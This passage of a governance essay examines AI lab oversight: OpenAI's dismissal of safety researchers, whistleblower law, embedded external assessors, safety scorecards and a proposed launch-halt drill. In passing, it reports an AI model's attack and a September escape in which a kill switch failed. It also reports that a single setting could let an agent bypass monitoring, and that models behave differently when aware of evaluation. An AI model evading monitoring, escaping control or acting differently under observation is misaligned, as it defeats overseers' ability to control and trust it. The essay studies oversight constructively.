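OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in the autumn of 2026 makes the silence of their former colleagues harder to interpret. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company wrote that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Forlini reports Korbak's and Wang's accounts. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack,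 and he says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that the company had granted her for recruiting and had failed to remove.

OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot say who is right. But employees who don't know exactly why their colleagues were dismissed will be careful around outside assessors, even if the dismissals were fair. A lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff after October 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that all is well than it would have been before.

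Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three researchers addressed their protest letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. Outsiders rarely know when the committee learned of a problem, but in this case they know that by 8 October it had a written warning that safety staff were afraid to speak. A statement from the committee on whether it interviewed anyone, and what it asked management to change, would be direct evidence of its willingness to act.

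### What whistleblower law protects

The most specific protection is in California's SB 53, which also penalizes labs for breaking their published safety frameworks. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of frontier models from gagging or punishing certain employees who report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees don't need proof, only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

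The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified, but Coxon might not have. It covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not cover an essay in The Atlantic, a post on X or a conversation with METR.

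Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about a suspected violation of law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public. An employee who suspected that the prospectus fraudulently misdescribed the trust's powers could report that to the SEC under this protection.

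Still, the most useful testimony about a governance mechanism often has little protection. An employee may know that the trustees never ask a question, or that executives settle everything before the committee meets. Neither is illegal or a specific danger to the public. She would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had broken its own published framework by skipping a committee review it promised.

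SB 53 also helps meet the information condition by giving boards reports that management has not filtered. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for these employees and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. However, Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they depend on someone else to pass the reports on.

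### Assessors inside the building

An embedded assessor works inside a lab with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. METR found, for example, that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack lasted six days, and the investigators could not query the model involved.

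Amodei then promised to host assessors permanently, and in September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published later that month, which included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Two of them have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the rest.

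| Assessor | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitoring planned | Samples of the run's models, transcripts and monitoring records |
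| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though such a model was behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only with formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

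Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, that OpenAI approves those employees in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

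The critics are right about the gap between the promise and the pilot. Because of that gap, if Apollo finds no sign of subversion, readers will need to know how likely it was to find any with the access it had. The right to describe the limits of its access publicly may prove the most valuable term Apollo obtained.

### Does anyone assess the assessors' last resort?

All four assessments concern models, tests and monitoring, and none covers the Safety and Security Committee. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that check claims about capabilities and safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a broader scope, on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the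 model.

Charnock and colleagues mention governance only in an appendix, where they suggest that assessors could watch how a lab makes, escalates and documents decisions, and compare this with its written policies. Yet their main proposal relies on governing bodies such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, to which assessors would take serious unresolved concerns. They concede that this helps only if the body is independent and can compel action, but assessors would be relying on a body that no assessor has examined.

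OpenAI's pilot may also produce some evidence about its committee as a side effect. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If executives refused a request and the committee ordered them to grant it on appeal, there would be a documented case of the committee overruling management, with management's original position on record. The stakes would be low, so the case would be weak evidence of how the committee would handle a flagship launch, but it would still be useful because no such case is public today.

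AI labs may soon have outside auditors. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, to carry out an accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may choose auditors before the standards are settled. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping the accord. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only to check compliance with that law.

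Whether these auditors will examine a board depends on how the January standards define a control. Financial auditing offers a precedent. The 2004 American standard on financial controls required auditors to judge how well the board's audit committee oversaw the company's reporting, and to treat ineffective oversight as a strong sign of a serious weakness. An AI lab's auditor under a similar requirement would have to ask when the safety committee learned of a problem and what it did next. A known flaw in the precedent is that the audit committee usually hires the auditor who judges it.

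### Why scorecards reward disclosure

Several organizations already grade labs from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) uses grades from A+ to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, partly because the graders saw its public benefit corporation status as a sign of commitment. OpenAI came second and earned praise as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy.

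Scorecards use both facts because they are true and easy to check, but neither is strong evidence of how a lab behaves. If 70% of labs where staff can safely raise concerns would publish a whistleblowing policy, and 50% of other labs would, then finding a policy raises the probability that a lab's staff can safely do so from 30% to only 38%. OpenAI had been praised for its policy for over a year when the three dismissed employees wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. The policy may be excellent and the fear unjustified, but a point for publishing the policy doesn't show whether either is true.

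Some of the graders' evidence also comes from the companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains OpenAI's own account of which outside groups tested its models. Other scorecards explicitly measure disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores disclosure item by item, and gave OpenAI 0 on how it acquires training data, although the company had published a general sentence about its sources. Because this kind of scale measures disclosure, a lab could get full marks for a reckless practice if it described the practice precisely.

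Scorecards push companies to publish more, which helps everyone else. But once a document earns points, labs with ineffective governance bodies will publish it too, so it becomes weaker evidence. Graders could make points harder for those labs to earn by scoring measures that take effort to do well on, such as how many days a trust's seats were vacant or how long before a launch the committee received the test results.

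### Evidence a company could create

Companies would have to start recording much of this. The table lists six kinds of evidence a lab could produce within a year and the conditions each one tests.

| Evidence | Conditions it tests | How to game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of matters referred, advice given and advice refused | Information, willingness | Refer trivial matters and discuss serious ones by telephone | A part-time clerk, and records that a court might demand |
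| Minutes published after a delay | Information, willingness | Hold the real argument before the meeting | Less frank discussion and some lost secrets |
| An annual statement by each trustee, with dissents | Willingness, information | Agree on bland wording and drop dissenters at the next reappointment | A few days' work, and bad press after a dissent |
| Published governing agreements | Power, durability | Put the decisive terms in a side letter | Very little |
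| Rehearsed emergencies with an outside observer | Power, information | Rehearse easy cases and warn people beforehand | A few days of senior people's time |
| Expectations filed before a hard case | Willingness, effect | Write vague or padded ones | Little money, but less freedom to improvise |

A useful register must record when management learned of each matter and when the governance body did. The gap between these dates is the simplest available measure of the condition of information. Entries should also give management's original proposal, so that readers can see what changed before the final decision. The American surveillance court mentioned earlier produced a count of such changes in only three months. Lawyers will object that outsiders can sue for such records. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that sharing board minutes may expose the minutes to compelled disclosure. A lab could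 publish yearly counts and dates first, and the entries themselves once the models are obsolete.

Publishing minutes can discourage dissent. The US Federal Reserve releases minutes of its interest rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993, when they learned that the public would read the transcripts. A lab's committee would probably react the same way. A delay of a year or two seems a fair compromise. The executives who lost the argument may still be in their jobs, but few of a model's secrets will still matter by then.

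Trustees should answer fixed questions, because free text invites praise. They should say whether they learned of any release only after it happened, whether the company refused them information, and whether it did anything they had advised against. Each trustee should sign separately, since a joint statement hides minority views. Securities rules already require a little of this disclosure for directors. A listed American company must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must file any letter the director writes about it. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board before that rule applied to the company. The rule now covers his former colleagues on the board but not the trustees, though Anthropic could voluntarily make the same disclosures about them.

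The governing agreements are the easiest evidence to provide. Anthropic could release the full trust agreement, and OpenAI could release the contract between the Foundation and the company. Each company could include a signed declaration that no other document changes the terms. The agreements would reveal few technical secrets, so a company that still withholds them gives outsiders a small reason for suspicion.

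Plans filed in advance could partly show what management would have done without the committee. Before each committee review, management would deposit a sealed plan with an outside party, stating its intended launch date and safeguards. The committee would deposit a note stating what result would make it refuse and what a fix would have to achieve. Outsiders could open both a year later. Management could cheat by filing an early date it never meant to keep, so that the committee seems to have won a delay. Booked advertising, reserved computing power and notices to customers would help expose this, because faking them to match the false date would cost money. Launches also slip for engineering reasons, and the delays to launches where the committee asked for nothing would show by how much. OpenAI launches often enough for this comparison to become useful within two or three years.

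### A drill six days before launch

American nuclear plants rehearse an emergency with local authorities at least every two years while federal evaluators watch. Robinson wants labs to work as rigorously as nuclear plants, and a safety committee could run similar drills at little expense.

In this invented drill, a lab plans to release a model on a Thursday. At 9:00 on the Friday before, an outside observer hands a test engineer a file marked "exercise". According to the file, an unskilled user got the model to plan an attack on a hospital's power supply, and the safeguards missed it. Everyone who receives the file knows it is a drill but responds as if it were real. Only the observer and one company lawyer know the date in advance.

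| Time | What happens | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9:00 | The engineer gets the result | Whom she tells, and when |
| Friday afternoon | Her managers write a summary | What they leave out or soften |
| Saturday, 9:00 | The deadline for telling the committee's chair | Who told the chair, and whether the engineer could have done so herself |
| Sunday | The committee meets | Attendance, the data members ask for, and whether they get it |
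| Monday, noon | The committee decides | Votes, reasons, and conditions for lifting a halt |
| Monday afternoon | The observer introduces a cost estimate, news of a rival's launch, and a request from the chief executive to release with a warning | Whether the decision changes, and which argument changed it |
| Tuesday | The order reaches the engineers who control the release | The time until a simulated stop, and anyone who disputes the committee's right to order it |

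The observer would write down the criteria for passing before the drill. The chair must be told within 24 hours, the members must see the raw results as well as the summary, and the stop must take effect within an hour of the order. If the committee reverses its decision on Monday afternoon, it must cite new safety evidence.

Comparing the engineer's result with her managers' summary may reveal the most. If "the safeguards missed it" has become "some edge cases remain" by Saturday, managers have probably softened the committee's briefings on real launches in the same way. Tuesday's step also matters, given that one of OpenAI's kill switches failed during the September escape. The lab can actually carry out that step on a copy of the release system, without interrupting service to customers.

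The main drawbacks are that a drill would take up a weekend for perhaps a dozen people and that word of it could leak. At a listed company, a rumor about a dangerous model could move the share price, so every page would need to be marked "exercise". Companies could game the drill by choosing an easy scenario or letting staff learn the date in advance. An assessor already working in the building would be well placed to observe, and should pick both the scenario and the day. Charnock and colleagues note that surprise visits are normal in food safety and nuclear safeguards, but that labs may be reluctant to accept them voluntarily.

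Failing a drill would be more informative than passing one. Suppose a working committee passes 90% of such drills and an ineffective one passes 60%, because it can still hold a meeting. A pass then raises a 30% belief that the committee works to 39%, while a failure lowers it to 10%. In process-tracing terms, the drill is closer to a hoop test than to a smoking gun.

Passing the drill would show that news of a flaw can reach the members, that enough of them answer their phones on a Sunday, and that engineers know whose order to obey. It would be much weaker evidence that members are willing to vote for a real halt, because they know that no revenue depends on their vote and that an observer is taking notes. Apollo's work with OpenAI found that AI models also behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The drill would barely test whether a halt would last, since the chief executive's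 request on Monday is scripted, whereas in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in response to the directors' decision. And because the flaw in the file is imaginary, engineers have nothing to repair, so the drill cannot show whether a real halt would have led to a safer model.
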